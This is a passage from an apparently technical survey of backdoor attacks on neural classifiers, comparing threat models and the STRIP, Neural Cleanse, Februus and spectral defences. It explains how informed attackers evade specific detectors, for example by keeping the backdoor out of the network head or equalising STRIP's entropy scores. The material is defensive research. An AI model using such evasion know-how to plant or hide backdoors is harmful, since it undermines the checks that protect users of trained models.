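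A model's training settings also affect how readily it learns the shortcut. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) measured how fast models learn a backdoor as the poisoned examples gain influence, and found some settings under which models resisted the attack and were still highly accurate on clean inputs.

### Where the linear picture stops being a guide

A linear classifier can only give the trigger a fixed weight, whereas a neural network can build a detector for it. Seddik and Seddik studied the smallest model that can do this, which adds a squared term to the linear score:

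f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

Here u is the direction the squared term responds to, and β is the term's weight. Training on clean data sets β to zero, but poisoned data makes the term useful. If u lines up with the trigger, the squared term grows with α² and the trained β grows with πα², so their product is proportional to πα⁴. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples therefore needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong, rather than ten times as strong for the linear classifier. A defender who relies on the linear estimate will expect a more visible trigger than the attacker needs.

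Seddik and Seddik tested the attack on data drawn from bell-shaped distributions fitted to handwritten 3s and 8s. With 1% of one class poisoned and α = 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% without it. This does not show how the attack would do on the digits themselves. The researchers also set u to the best direction in advance. When they trained u along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

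The trigger's effect on an ordinary image does not determine how much of that effect survives a disturbance such as blending. An equal blend halves the trigger's contribution to u·x, which cuts its contribution to the squared term to about a quarter. If the trigger in the earlier example worked only through such a term, T would have to exceed 32, rather than 16, for the trigger to survive every blend. A different detector might respond at full strength to a half-faded trigger, and then T would only have to exceed 8.

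T also doesn't have to be the same for every image. It varies slightly even in a linear classifier when the trigger is a patch, because the patch replaces the pixels underneath and its effect depends on what they were. A neural network can make T depend much more on the rest of the picture. In the linear example, a trigger too weak to work on every image succeeds on those whose scores were already closest to the target. A network can instead learn to respond to the trigger only in images from one class, as in the system administrator example.

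## What the attacker and the defender are assumed to know

In the linear example, an attacker has no reason to care whether T is 10 or 20 unless he knows that the defender blends incoming images. If he knows this, he would want T to be only just above the 8 that the trigger needs. The same defence can therefore do well or badly in a test depending on what the researchers let the attacker know. Researchers set out these assumptions in a threat model, which states what each side wants, can do and knows.

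### The parts of a threat model

The first part of a threat model is the attacker's goal, including the attack success rate he needs, which depends on how he will use the backdoor. If he has four independent attempts to get past a face-recognition lock, a trigger that works half the time gives him a 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, chance of getting in. A defence that cut attack success from 100% to 50% would therefore hardly hinder him.

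The attacker's powers are the things he can change, and Abad and colleagues place them on a scale. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, the training process and the data, perhaps because he trains and publishes the model himself. A black-box attacker has very little access. He might put stickers on real stop signs and hope somebody photographs them for a training set. Everything in between is gray-box. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting triggers in speech recordings, uses "gray-box" for attackers who can poison training data but cannot touch the training process.

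White-box and black-box also describe the defender's access. A white-box defender can inspect the model's weights, while a black-box defender can only send inputs and read the outputs. The attacker and defender may have different levels of access. For example, if a company trains a backdoor into a model and sells its predictions over the internet, the company is a white-box attacker and its customers are black-box defenders.

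Defenders also have different goals. STRIP and STEP check each input as it arrives, whereas Neural Cleanse checks the whole model before anyone uses it. Februus, which Doan and colleagues built, removes the suspected trigger from the image, fills in the gap and has the model classify the result. They chose this approach because a self-driving car has to act on a road sign even if the image looks suspicious. Nearly 60% of the defences in the survey by Abad and colleagues start from a finished model, and another 33% intervene during training.

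The last part of the threat model covers what the defender knows about the backdoor (whether it exists, what the trigger looks like, and which label is the target) and what data the defender has for comparison. Abad and colleagues assume throughout that the defender has some clean examples that the trainer did not use, an assumption they describe as standard in the literature.

### Control over training is not knowledge of the defence

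In the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues give the attacker "maximum capability". He has full access to the training data and the network, and he chooses the trigger's pattern, size and position. This assumption doesn't specify whether he knows about STRIP. In most of their tests he acts as if he doesn't, since he poisons the data in the ordinary way and makes no attempt to avoid detection.

Near the end of the paper, Gao and colleagues introduce an attacker who does know that STRIP measures how random the model's predictions are, and who tries to make clean and triggered inputs score alike. He only needs to make further changes to the training data, and he was already assumed to be able to do more than that, so he differs from the earlier attacker only in what he knows.

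An attacker with less control over training can also know more about the defense. The dishonest employee that Chen and colleagues imagined can add only a few images to the training set, but he may know exactly which detector his company runs, while an outside contractor who trains the whole network may not.

Some attacks need both knowledge of the defense and control of the training. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, describe a detector called HTell. It feeds random numbers into the last layers of a network (the "head") and checks whether one class receives suspiciously strong responses. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows this can easily evade HTell by keeping the backdoor out of the head. This requires control of the training, so the employee could not do it even if he knew how HTell works.

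A stated threat model can make the attacker sound better informed than he is. In *ARCGEN* (2025), Yang, Luo and colleagues assume "strong adversaries with complete knowledge of the models". The models are the attacker's own and he already controls their training, so knowing them adds little, and the assumption does not include knowledge of the defender's detector. The threat models for STRIP, Februus, HTell and STEP also omit whether the attacker knows about the defence. The STRIP, Februus and HTell researchers later test attacks aimed at their own methods. Wang and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows about STEP but leave the test to future work.

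### Grades of knowledge

An attacker's knowledge of a defence can be anything from none to complete, and it helps to separate four grades.

A naive attacker knows nothing about the defence. He chooses the trigger and the poisoning rate to get high attack success and clean accuracy, and whether the defence catches him depends on side effects he never considered.

An attacker may instead know only the general family of defence. He might expect the defender to look for small triggers, or for predictions that hardly change when the image does, without knowing the exact method. He can then choose a kind of backdoor that the whole family handles poorly. Gao and colleagues tested five such variants, including transparent triggers, very large triggers and backdoors that work only on certain classes. They describe these as "to some extent" adaptive attacks, but aimed at backdoor defences in general.

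An attacker who knows the defender's exact algorithm can run it himself. He trains a candidate network, computes the score the defender would compute, and changes the backdoor if the score would reveal it. He still has to guess the defender's settings. The attacker who tried to equalise STRIP's scores had this level of knowledge, since he knew what STRIP measures but used his own training images in place of the defender's.

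An attacker with complete knowledge also has the thresholds, the held-out data and the random choices, so he can check in advance whether a particular triggered photograph will get through. This is possible only if the defender fixes the random choices beforehand, for example by storing one set of images to blend with every input. If the defence draws new images each time, even the defender doesn't know the next draw, and an attacker can know at most the pool they come from.

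An attacker can also learn more about the defense after the model is in use. If he can send inputs to the system and see which ones it rejects, he can estimate the rejection threshold by trial and error. A threat model should therefore state whether he gets this feedback.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the search for a key

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed a similar question when he argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a short piece of information, should have to stay secret. Many people have to know the method, and replacing it is slow and expensive, but two users can change a key in minutes.

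Under this principle, researchers who study backdoors should assume that the attacker has read the paper. This is realistic for published defences, since about 80% of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed come with source code, and Gao and colleagues released the code for STRIP. It is less clear what would then serve as the key, the part that the defender keeps secret.

The trigger is an obvious candidate for the attacker's secret, and Chen and colleagues call it a key. Only the attacker knows the pattern, even though everyone knows how poisoning works. A three-by-three square of black and white pixels has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns and fits into a 28-by-28 image in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, which makes 346,112 combinations. A defender could try all of them on a handful of images. If each pixel can take any of 256 shades of grey, there are 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, patterns for each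 position, far too many to try.

A trigger is a poor key by the standards of cryptography. A slightly wrong trigger often works, as Gu and colleagues found with their Post-it note, whereas a good cipher's key is useless with one wrong digit. A defender can therefore start from a pattern that changes a few predictions and improve it step by step, which is roughly how Neural Cleanse searches. The target label adds almost no secrecy, because a defender facing a ten-class model has only ten labels to try. An input-agnostic trigger is also the same each time, so a single captured photograph can reveal the pattern for every later use.

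The defender's candidates are the threshold, the held-out data and the random choices, and none of them is hard to estimate. STRIP's threshold shows why. The defender fits a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, to the scores of clean inputs. For a given false rejection rate, the threshold is then

μ + zσ,

where z is the point of the standard normal distribution below which that share of clean inputs falls. For the digit network with the nine-pixel square, μ was 0.196 and σ was 0.074. At a false rejection rate of 1%, z is −2.33 and the formula gives 0.024, close to the 0.026 that Gao and colleagues report. At 2% and 3%, it gives 0.044 and 0.057, and they report 0.046 and 0.058.

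An attacker who trained the network can estimate μ and σ from his own clean digits. He doesn't know which false rejection rate the defender chose, but STRIP flags inputs with low scores, so a triggered image that scores above 0.058 passes at all three settings. Keeping the threshold secret only forces him to aim for a slightly higher score.

Choosing the images at random helps the defender little for a similar reason. STRIP's score in these tests is an average over 100 blends. If single-blend scores have a standard deviation of s, the average varies by only about s/10 from one draw to the next, so an attacker who blends with similar images of his own will get nearly the same score. Keeping the images secret would protect the defender only if they differed from any the attacker could obtain.

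Other defences have settings that might work better as secrets. Februus has a sensitivity setting that controls how much of the picture it removes. Doan and colleagues point out that the defender can change it at any time, though they suggest doing so to suit the application, not for secrecy. The ARCGEN detector feeds a model a set of artificial inputs, which Yang and colleagues call queries, and classifies the model from its outputs. The defender finds these queries by training, so he could train a new private set at any time. An attacker could train a set too, so secrecy would help only if evading the attacker's set did not also mean evading the defender's.

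Yu and colleagues found that HTell recovered much of its lost performance when they moved the random numbers to an earlier layer of the network. The choice of layer could therefore act as a kind of key, but a network has a limited number of layers, and an attacker who expects the move could prepare for several of them.

### What six defences assume

The table compares the assumptions behind six defences. The entries for Neural Cleanse follow the descriptions that later researchers give of it.

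| Defence | Access to the model | Clean data | Triggered samples | Trigger and target | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP (2019) | Probability of each class | Small held-out set, no labels needed | None | Unknown | None |
| Neural Cleanse (2019) | Outputs and, by most accounts, gradients | Held-out set | None | Unknown, so the search covers every label | Reference models for setting the threshold |
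| Februus (2019) | Gradients and internal features | Labelled set for checking the model, unlabelled images for building the defence | None | Unknown | A network that fills in missing parts of images |
| ARCGEN (2025) | Probability of each class | Data resembling the training data | None from the attacker | Unknown | Clean and backdoored models that the defender trains |
| HTell (2026) | Output of the head for chosen inputs | None for the model under test | None | Unknown | 85 clean and 485 backdoored models for calibration |
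| STEP (2026) | Predicted label only | Clean reference recordings | None | Unknown | None |

None of these defenders has triggered samples from the attacker. Gao and colleagues justify this by arguing that an attacker who supplies a finished model is extremely unlikely to send the poisoned data with it. They conclude that two earlier defences, which search the training set for poisoned examples, do not work here. A customer who collects her own data from untrusted sources does have the poisoned examples, but she doesn't know which ones they are.

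A defender who calls the trigger "unknown" still assumes something about it. Gao and colleagues limit their threat model to input-agnostic triggers and some variants, and when they test a source-specific backdoor they call it out of scope. Doan and colleagues also focus on triggers that work on any input. Both groups present the assumption behind their defence as a description of what the attacker wants. A reader who looks only at the attacker's broad powers can easily miss that the researchers have ruled out some ways of using them.

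Papers also use the terms for model access inconsistently. Gao and colleagues class Neural Cleanse as black-box because they reserve "white-box" for methods that read a network's inner neurons. Wang and colleagues class methods that reconstruct triggers, including Neural Cleanse, as white-box, and Yang and colleagues note that such methods often need gradients. Someone who has the weights can easily compute gradients, but a customer of an online service normally can't get them. If the service returns only a label, the customer can use STEP but not STRIP, which needs the probabilities.

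HTell requires the defender to feed numbers directly into the model's head, an unusual kind of access that few online services would allow. Yu and colleagues write that the defender needs neither the weights nor the gradients, as in a black-box setting.

Yu and colleagues also describe HTell as data-free, meaning that the defender has neither examples from the suspect model's data nor substitutes for them. However, they trained 570 models to calibrate it, which requires someone to have data and some idea of what backdoors look like. They set the threshold for each type of network to catch as many backdoored models as possible while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of clean ones. The threshold does not always carry over between data sets. For classifiers built on a ready-made image encoder, it was 0.179 for one data set and 0.081 for another.

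Yu and colleagues tested how much HTell depends on a trusted calibration set by mixing clean and backdoored models and ranking them by HTell's score, without a threshold. Average precision, which is 100% when every backdoored model ranks above every clean one, stayed above 91% even when half the models had backdoors. But Yu and colleagues used a different rule for backdoors without a single target class, and a defender who knows nothing about the attack can't tell which rule to apply, though he could apply both and accept more false alarms.

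A defender's ignorance of the model can matter as much as ignorance of the trigger. Yang and colleagues tested two earlier detectors that, like their own ARCGEN, learn from example models. Both had an area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) above 0.91 on a simple type of network they had been trained on, but at most 0.54 on MobileNetV2, a type they had not seen. ARCGEN is meant to close this gap, since a black-box defender often doesn't know what type of network he is testing.

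Wang and colleagues give a similar example from speech with SCALE-UP, a detector that makes the input stronger and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It did no better than chance on their main speech models, because these adjust every recording to a standard level before classifying it, which cancels the change. It scored above 98% on a speaker-verification system without this step. A defender who can only query the model may not know whether it includes the step.

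The attacker's powers in a written threat model can also differ from those in the experiments. Wang and colleagues describe an adversary who poisons a small fraction of the training data, but they poisoned 20% of it in their tests. According to Abad and colleagues, rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the literature, and only about a tenth of papers use 20%. Poisoning more examples generally makes the trigger stronger, so results at 20% may not hold for an attacker who can alter only a few recordings.

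### How often researchers consider an adaptive attacker

Of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed, about 106 (58%) consider an adaptive attacker. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences, which supplied roughly a quarter of the papers. Yet Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that defences are "almost never" tested against attackers who know how the defence works.

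The two statements can be partly reconciled if considering an attacker requires less than testing one. Wang and colleagues, for instance, argue in a paragraph that evading both halves of STEP would be difficult, and a lenient reader could count this as considering an adaptive attacker. This can't be the whole explanation, because Abad and colleagues say they recorded whether the researchers behind each paper tested an adaptive attacker.

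A better explanation is that "adaptive" covers more than one level of attacker knowledge. Yu and colleagues use the word in two ways in one paper. They first test HTell against "adaptive patch attacks", ready-made attacks that other researchers designed to evade backdoor detection in general, and later against attacks aimed at HTell itself. HTell caught 87 of the 88 models with ready-made attacks and a much smaller share of the models with attacks aimed at it. If the 58% includes papers that tested only ready-made attacks, tests against an attacker who knows the exact defence could be far less common.

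Both statements could then be true, but only the first is based on a count. Abad and colleagues also recorded what each paper assumed the attacker knew about the defence, and breaking down the 58% by that assumption would settle the question. Until that is done, "almost never" is best read as a judgement about the quality of the tests. Abad and colleagues add that considering an adaptive attacker is not enough to show that a defence works.

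Their own experiments don't fill the gap. They ran about 15 defences, each on its default settings, against the same five attacks. They describe some of these attacks as adaptive, but none was tailored to a particular defence, since each attack stayed the same for every defence.

The survey's figure on data sets has a similar problem. According to the introduction, over 73% of defences are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but according to the conclusion, 73% are evaluated only on those two. The first version is more likely to be right, because Abad and colleagues also report that most defences are tested on three data sets. ImageNet-1K appears in about 20% of the papers.

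The choice of dataset affects what each side can plausibly know. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are public, so the attacker's training images and the defender's held-out images come from the same files. In tests on these datasets, the attacker can easily get the held-out images, and the defender has plenty of clean examples. A hospital that buys a model for reading scans might have few clean examples of its own, but the attacker might never have seen similar scans.

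### Reasons to study weaker attackers

Not every attacker will study a defence. An ordinary backdoor takes little effort to plant. Yu and colleagues cite an attack that plants one in a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds by editing its weights. Evading a particular detector takes more work, and an attacker who only wants a vulnerable system can look for one without a detector. But once one attacker has done the work, others can copy it. Evasion also need not harm the model much. In tests by Yu and colleagues, keeping the backdoor out of the head lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on average.

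A defender can also keep his choice of defence secret. An attacker who publishes a backdoored model for anyone to download can't know which defences each user will run, so he has to prepare for many at once. He also has to finish the backdoor before release, while users can later test the model with methods that didn't exist at the time. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender may use this advantage but shouldn't depend on it. One precaution by the attacker may also defeat several defences. Yu and colleagues note that keeping the backdoor out of the head works against at least two detectors besides HTell.

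The best reason to assume a weaker attacker is that many attackers lack access to the training process. Wang and colleagues point out that attacks requiring control over training or deployment are unrealistic in many settings. Limited power also restricts the kinds of backdoor an attacker can plant. Gao and colleagues give the example of federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model, each on their own data. To make a trigger work only on certain classes, the attacker must also train the network on triggered images from other classes with their correct labels, but may not control any data from those classes. An input-agnostic backdoor is easier to plant, so defenders have some reason to concentrate on it.

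Tests with naive attackers can also rule out defences. Abad and colleagues found that the simple patch attack from *BadNets* still had an average success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100 against a defence called compatibility clustering. They warn that a defence that copes with difficult attacks may fail against easy ones, so a test against an informed attacker can't replace the simpler test.

These arguments support limits on the attacker's power better than limits on his knowledge. A defender can often find out whether someone is able to alter the training data or the weights, which depends on contracts, passwords and who employs him. But an attacker needs no such access to read a published paper. Most of the STRIP tests therefore assume an unlikely attacker, one who controls the entire training process but knows nothing about a defence whose code is public.

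## Defences built on the trigger working for every input

STRIP and the other well-known defences of 2018 and 2019 work very well against an attacker who knows nothing about them. Newer methods have overtaken them, and researchers now use them mainly as baselines, but later detectors rely on the same properties of backdoored models. All of these defences exploit the trigger's ability to override an input's content. Each also makes an assumption that is not part of the definition of an input-agnostic backdoor, for example that the trigger is small or sits in one place.

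### STRIP: blending other images over the input

STRIP's premise is that a triggered input keeps the target label whatever image the defender blends over it, while a clean input's label changes from blend to blend. Gao and colleagues blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and their digit network's predictions varied. After they added the square trigger to the 8, the network predicted the target label, 7, for each of the same blends.

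The detector checks one input at a time. It draws N clean images at random from the defender's held-out set, blends each with the input, and runs the N blends through the model. For the nth blend, it computes the Shannon entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty:

H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i,

where y_i is the probability the model gives to class i and the sum runs over all classes. The input's score H is the average of the N entropies, and STRIP flags the input if H does not exceed a threshold. H_n is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of about 3.32 when the model spreads the probability evenly.

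This formula never compares the labels of different blends, so it doesn't quite measure what the premise describes. Suppose the model labelled the four blends of the clean 8 as 5, 3, 0 and 7, each with complete confidence. The labels would all differ, but every H_n would be zero and STRIP would flag a clean image. Conversely, suppose a trigger made the model give every blend a 60% probability of being a 7 and a 40% probability of being one other digit. The label would never change, but H would be 0.97, far above the threshold for digits, so STRIP would miss it. STRIP therefore also needs the model to be unsure about blends of clean images and confident about blends of triggered ones.

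The model's predictions for blends of clean digits are only slightly uncertain. Their average score was 0.196 in the tests with the square, about the entropy of a prediction that gives one class 97% probability and another 3%. The averages were higher for the two CIFAR-10 models (0.97 and 1.11) and for the traffic signs in GTSRB (0.53), so digits leave the least room for a threshold between zero and clean inputs' scores.

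The defender sets this threshold using a normal curve fitted to the clean scores. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the threshold was 0.026 for the digits with the square, 0.081 for GTSRB, and 0.28 and 0.38 for the CIFAR-10 models. At a false rejection rate of 0.05%, the threshold for the digits would be below zero. Entropy can't be negative, so STRIP would then flag nothing.

At a false rejection rate of 1%, STRIP let through 1.85% of digits with the square and none of the triggered images from CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. Each rate was measured on 2,000 triggered images, so where the result was zero, the true rate could be as high as about 0.15%. A heart-shaped trigger on the digits also gave 0% at this setting, but 1.5% when the false rejection rate was 0.5%. Gao and colleagues report an average false acceptance rate of 0.46% when comparing STRIP with other detectors. This equals 1.85% divided by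 four, but they tested five combinations of images and trigger, which average 0.37%.

On CIFAR-10, the clean and triggered scores did not overlap. With the smaller of two triggers, the lowest clean score was 0.029 and the highest triggered score was below 10⁻⁸. The scores were less well separated in a network with only two convolutional layers, which classified about 70% of clean images correctly. On that network, STRIP missed 0.6% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 1%, but most of the images it missed were harmless because the trigger had lost its effect.

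STRIP needs the class probabilities, a few clean images and time to classify the blends. Gao and colleagues used 100 blends per input in their main tests but found ten sufficient for GTSRB. Making and classifying ten blends took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds to classify the original image. To choose the number of blends without any triggered inputs, they suggest increasing it until the spread of scores for clean inputs levels off.

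STRIP directly uses two of the three conditions for an input-agnostic backdoor. The held-out images come from many classes, so the trigger has to override content from all of them and lead to the same label each time. STRIP does not check whether triggered inputs carry the same trigger, because it never compares two of them. It also assumes that the trigger is strong enough to work after blending has faded it. In the linear example, this was the difference between a T of 8 and a T of 16.

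### Neural Cleanse: searching for a small trigger

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues look for the trigger itself. They assume that, in a backdoored model, it takes a much smaller change to send every input to the target label than to any other label. They picture the backdoor as a shortcut from the regions of the other classes into that of the target class.

If δ_i is the size of the smallest change that sends all inputs to label i, and |T| is the size of the trigger for target t, the premise is

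δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_i for every other label i.

The first inequality follows from the definition of an input-agnostic backdoor. The trigger is one change that sends all inputs to t, so the smallest such change can't be larger than the trigger. The second inequality depends on the assumption that the attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice.

To estimate δ_i, the defender treats label i as a possible target and searches for a mask m and a pattern p. The stamping function A combines them with an image as in an ordinary patch attack, except that the mask can take any value between 0 and 1. The search minimises

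ℓ(i, f(A(x))) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x. Here f gives the network's output, and the loss ℓ is small when the network assigns the changed images to label i. The size |m| is the sum of all the mask's values, so an opaque patch of four by four pixels has size 16. The weight λ sets the balance between a trigger that works and one that is small. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up with label i.

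The defender repeats the search for every label and looks for an outlier among the resulting sizes. The test uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a size s is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags any label whose size is below the median and whose index is above 2.

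Suppose the triggers found for a digit network's ten labels have sizes 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is 82.5 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 12.5, which becomes 18.5 when multiplied by the standard factor of 1.4826. The label with size 12 has an index of 70.5 / 18.5, or 3.8, so the defence flags it. The label with size 60 has an index of only 1.2. The MAD suits this task because one very small trigger hardly affects it, but it requires most labels to be free of backdoors.

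Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. They trained four themselves, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 10% to 20%. The other two were face recognisers that Liu, Ma and colleagues had altered for *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, with triggers covering 7% of the image. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2. The sample was small, and the two altered face recognisers shared one clean counterpart.

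Wang and colleagues say that a model with an index above 3 has a probability above 99.7% of being infected, but that figure is the share of a normal distribution that lies within three standard deviations of its mean. The probability that a model has a backdoor also depends on how many labels the defender checks and how common backdoors are. The trigger sizes don't seem to follow a normal distribution anyway. If they did, about 29 of the 1,283 labels in one clean face recogniser should have been flagged by chance, but none were. In the backdoored version, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target and 23 other labels. Wang and colleagues think the other 23 really are easier to attack.

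The recovered trigger can differ from the one the attacker planted. In the four networks with a white square, it appeared in the right place, though in the 65-person face recogniser it was less than a third of the original's size (171 against 576). In the two altered face recognisers, it appeared elsewhere, looked different and was much smaller, at 311 against the original's 3,481 in one and 574 against 3,598 in the other. (Wang and colleagues describe both as at least ten times smaller, but the second is only about six times smaller.) These recovered triggers still worked, and they activated the neurons most involved in the backdoor about half as strongly as the originals did. Neural Cleanse can therefore detect a backdoor without finding the attacker's trigger, but a filter that checked only for the recovered pattern could miss the real one.

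The defender needs clean labelled images, substantial computing power and access to gradients, because the search improves the mask and pattern by gradient descent. The published threshold of 2 comes from the normal distribution and requires no reference models, although Gao and colleagues write that users must train them to set the threshold. Wang and colleagues ran their searches on the training images, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have, but they report similar results with test images.

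The search time grows with the number of labels. A full search took 5.2 hours for the face recogniser with 1,283 labels and up to 17 days for the largest networks. A faster version stops each search early, ranks the labels by trigger size, and finishes the search only for the top 100 and another 100 chosen at random. It took 1.3 hours on the same face recogniser and gave almost the same anomaly index.

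Neural Cleanse relies on all three conditions of input-agnosticism, because it searches for one pattern that sends images of every class to one label. It also assumes that this pattern is small and that few labels have one.

### Februus: removing the most influential region

Februus repairs every image, with or without a trigger, before the model classifies it. It assumes that the trigger is the part of the image that contributes most to the prediction, so removing that part stops the attack.

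To find the region, Februus uses GradCAM, a method for showing which parts of an image led a network to its answer. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps, a_1, a_2 and so on, each showing where in the image a certain feature occurs. If c is the label the network predicts and y_c is its score before conversion to a probability, GradCAM gives each map a weight

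α_i = the average of ∂y_c/∂a_i over all positions in the map.

It then adds up the weighted maps, Σ α_i a_i, and replaces negative values with zero, which gives a heat map of the regions that support the predicted label. Removing the negative values helps to find a trigger. In a stamped 8 that the network classifies as a 7, the strokes typical of an 8 count against the prediction, so they should largely disappear from the map and leave the square.

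Februus places a box of neutral colour over the region of an image that most influences the model's prediction. The defender makes this region as large as possible while losing less than 2% of accuracy on held-out images. Classifying the image with the box in place would lower accuracy by as much as ten points, so Februus fills in the covered region before classification.

The repainting uses a generative adversarial network. A generator fills the gap, and other networks, called discriminators, are trained to distinguish its output from real images. One discriminator is given the whole image and another only the repaired patch. Doan and colleagues trained the system on unlabelled images with boxes of random size in random places, since the defender doesn't know where a trigger will be. The repaired image then goes to the original model, which still contains the backdoor.

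They tested Februus on four data sets, with triggers such as a flower, a Post-it note and a flag on a shirt:

| Data set | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on clean images before | Accuracy on clean images after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% |
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% |
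| BTSR (Belgian road signs) | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% |
| VGGFace2 (faces) | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% |

The rates of 0.00% suggest that these tests left out images of the target class, which would otherwise have counted as successes for the attacker.

According to the Februus abstract, repaired inputs lose no performance, whether clean or triggered. That is nearly true for faces and CIFAR-10, but accuracy on clean road signs fell by about 1.5 percentage points. After the repair, the model classified triggered road signs more accurately than clean ones, probably because Februus removes the sticker from a triggered sign but, on a clean sign, removes whatever the model was using to recognise it.

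Of the defences here, Februus depends least on the three conditions. It processes a single image and needs a compact trigger that dominates the prediction. The trigger doesn't have to be the same in other images, work on every class or lead to only one label. An input-agnostic trigger is likely to dominate, because it has to be strong to override any content, but it isn't necessarily compact.

SentiNet, an earlier detector that also inspired Februus, combines this premise with a direct test of whether a trigger works across inputs. As Gao and colleagues describe it, SentiNet cuts out the most influential region and pastes it onto other images. If the model then confidently misclassifies them, the region probably contains a trigger. SentiNet had a false acceptance rate of 5.74% at a false rejection rate of 6.04%, on different data sets from those used to test STRIP. A large trigger can defeat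 this test because pasting a large region hides most of the image underneath.

### Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering: separating poisoned from clean examples

Two defences from 2018 search a training set for poisoned images. They assume that poisoned and clean images with the same label produce different activations in the trained network, because the network uses different features to classify them. For example, it labels an ordinary 7 by its shape, but labels an 8 stamped with a square as a 7 because of the square.

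The earlier of the two, Spectral Signatures by Tran, Li and Madry, first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, it collects the feature vectors r that the network computes for that label's examples, along with their mean r̄. It finds the direction v in which the vectors vary most and gives each example the score

((r − r̄)·v)².

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. She has to decide in advance how many to remove.

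The other defence, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), splits the activations for each label into two clusters and checks whether one looks like a poisoned group, for example because it is unusually small. Gao and colleagues list its F1 score as nearly 100%. This score combines the share of poisoned examples that are found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

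The Spectral Signatures direction should point to the poison when poisoning adds more variance in one direction than the natural variation in every other direction. If a share ε of a label's examples is poisoned, and poisoning moves their feature vectors a distance d in that direction, the added variance is ε(1 − ε)d². For the 600 false sevens among roughly 5,000 real ones, ε is about 0.11 and the added variance is 0.096d². If ε were 0.01, the added variance would be 0.0099d², so the poisoned group would have to be about three times as far away to stand out equally well. When ε is above one half, the poisoned examples are the majority and the clean ones start to look like outliers.

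Both defences rely on all triggered examples leading to one label, because this puts the poisoned examples together. Using the same trigger every time helps by moving them in a similar direction, but the trigger does not have to work on every class. Both defences also assume that the network represents poisoned and clean examples differently enough to separate them. This does not always hold. In the network that Zhu and colleagues trained from random weights, the two groups were heavily mixed.

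### The premises compared

In the table, "indirectly" means that a defence benefits from a condition without relying on it.

| Defence | Same trigger for every input? | Works on every class? | Leads to one label? | What the defence adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | The trigger survives blending and keeps the model confident |
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | Yes | Yes | The trigger is small, and few labels have one |
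| Februus | No | No | No | The trigger is compact and dominates the prediction |
| Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering | Indirectly | No | Yes | Poisoned examples stand apart inside the network, usually as a minority |

The last column matters most for an attacker who wants to keep an input-agnostic trigger. Giving up the three conditions would change the kind of backdoor he has, but he can make the trigger large or spread it over the whole image and still have it work on every input.

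### How the older defences fared in 2025

Most of the original tests of these defences used small images and the simple patch attack. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. They used four network architectures and three data sets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), and poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data. The defences they tested included Neural Cleanse and Spectral Signatures but not STRIP, Februus or Activation Clustering.

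Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on ten poisoned models. The detectors generally recognised models with a successful patch backdoor or with AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. They missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack that Abad and colleagues class as sample-specific. These results fit the premise of Neural Cleanse but are not a clean test of it, because Narcissus was also a weaker attack than the patch. Its average success rate on CIFAR-100 was about 69%, compared with 98% for the patch.

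Spectral Signatures did badly. The table gives its results on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and architectures. The second column is calculated for attacks that change labels, using the 500 training images in each class.

| Share of all training images poisoned | Share of the target label's images poisoned | Attack success with the defence | Clean accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% | 53.6% |
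| 1% | 50% | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| 5% | 83% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 95% | 95.3% | 46.5% |

Averaged over the four rates, attack success was about 70%. Without any defence it was about 74%, so Spectral Signatures achieved very little. Abad and colleagues write that it often preserves clean accuracy, but here the average fell from about 75% to 53%. (These comparisons are approximate, since some attacks did not run at every rate.)

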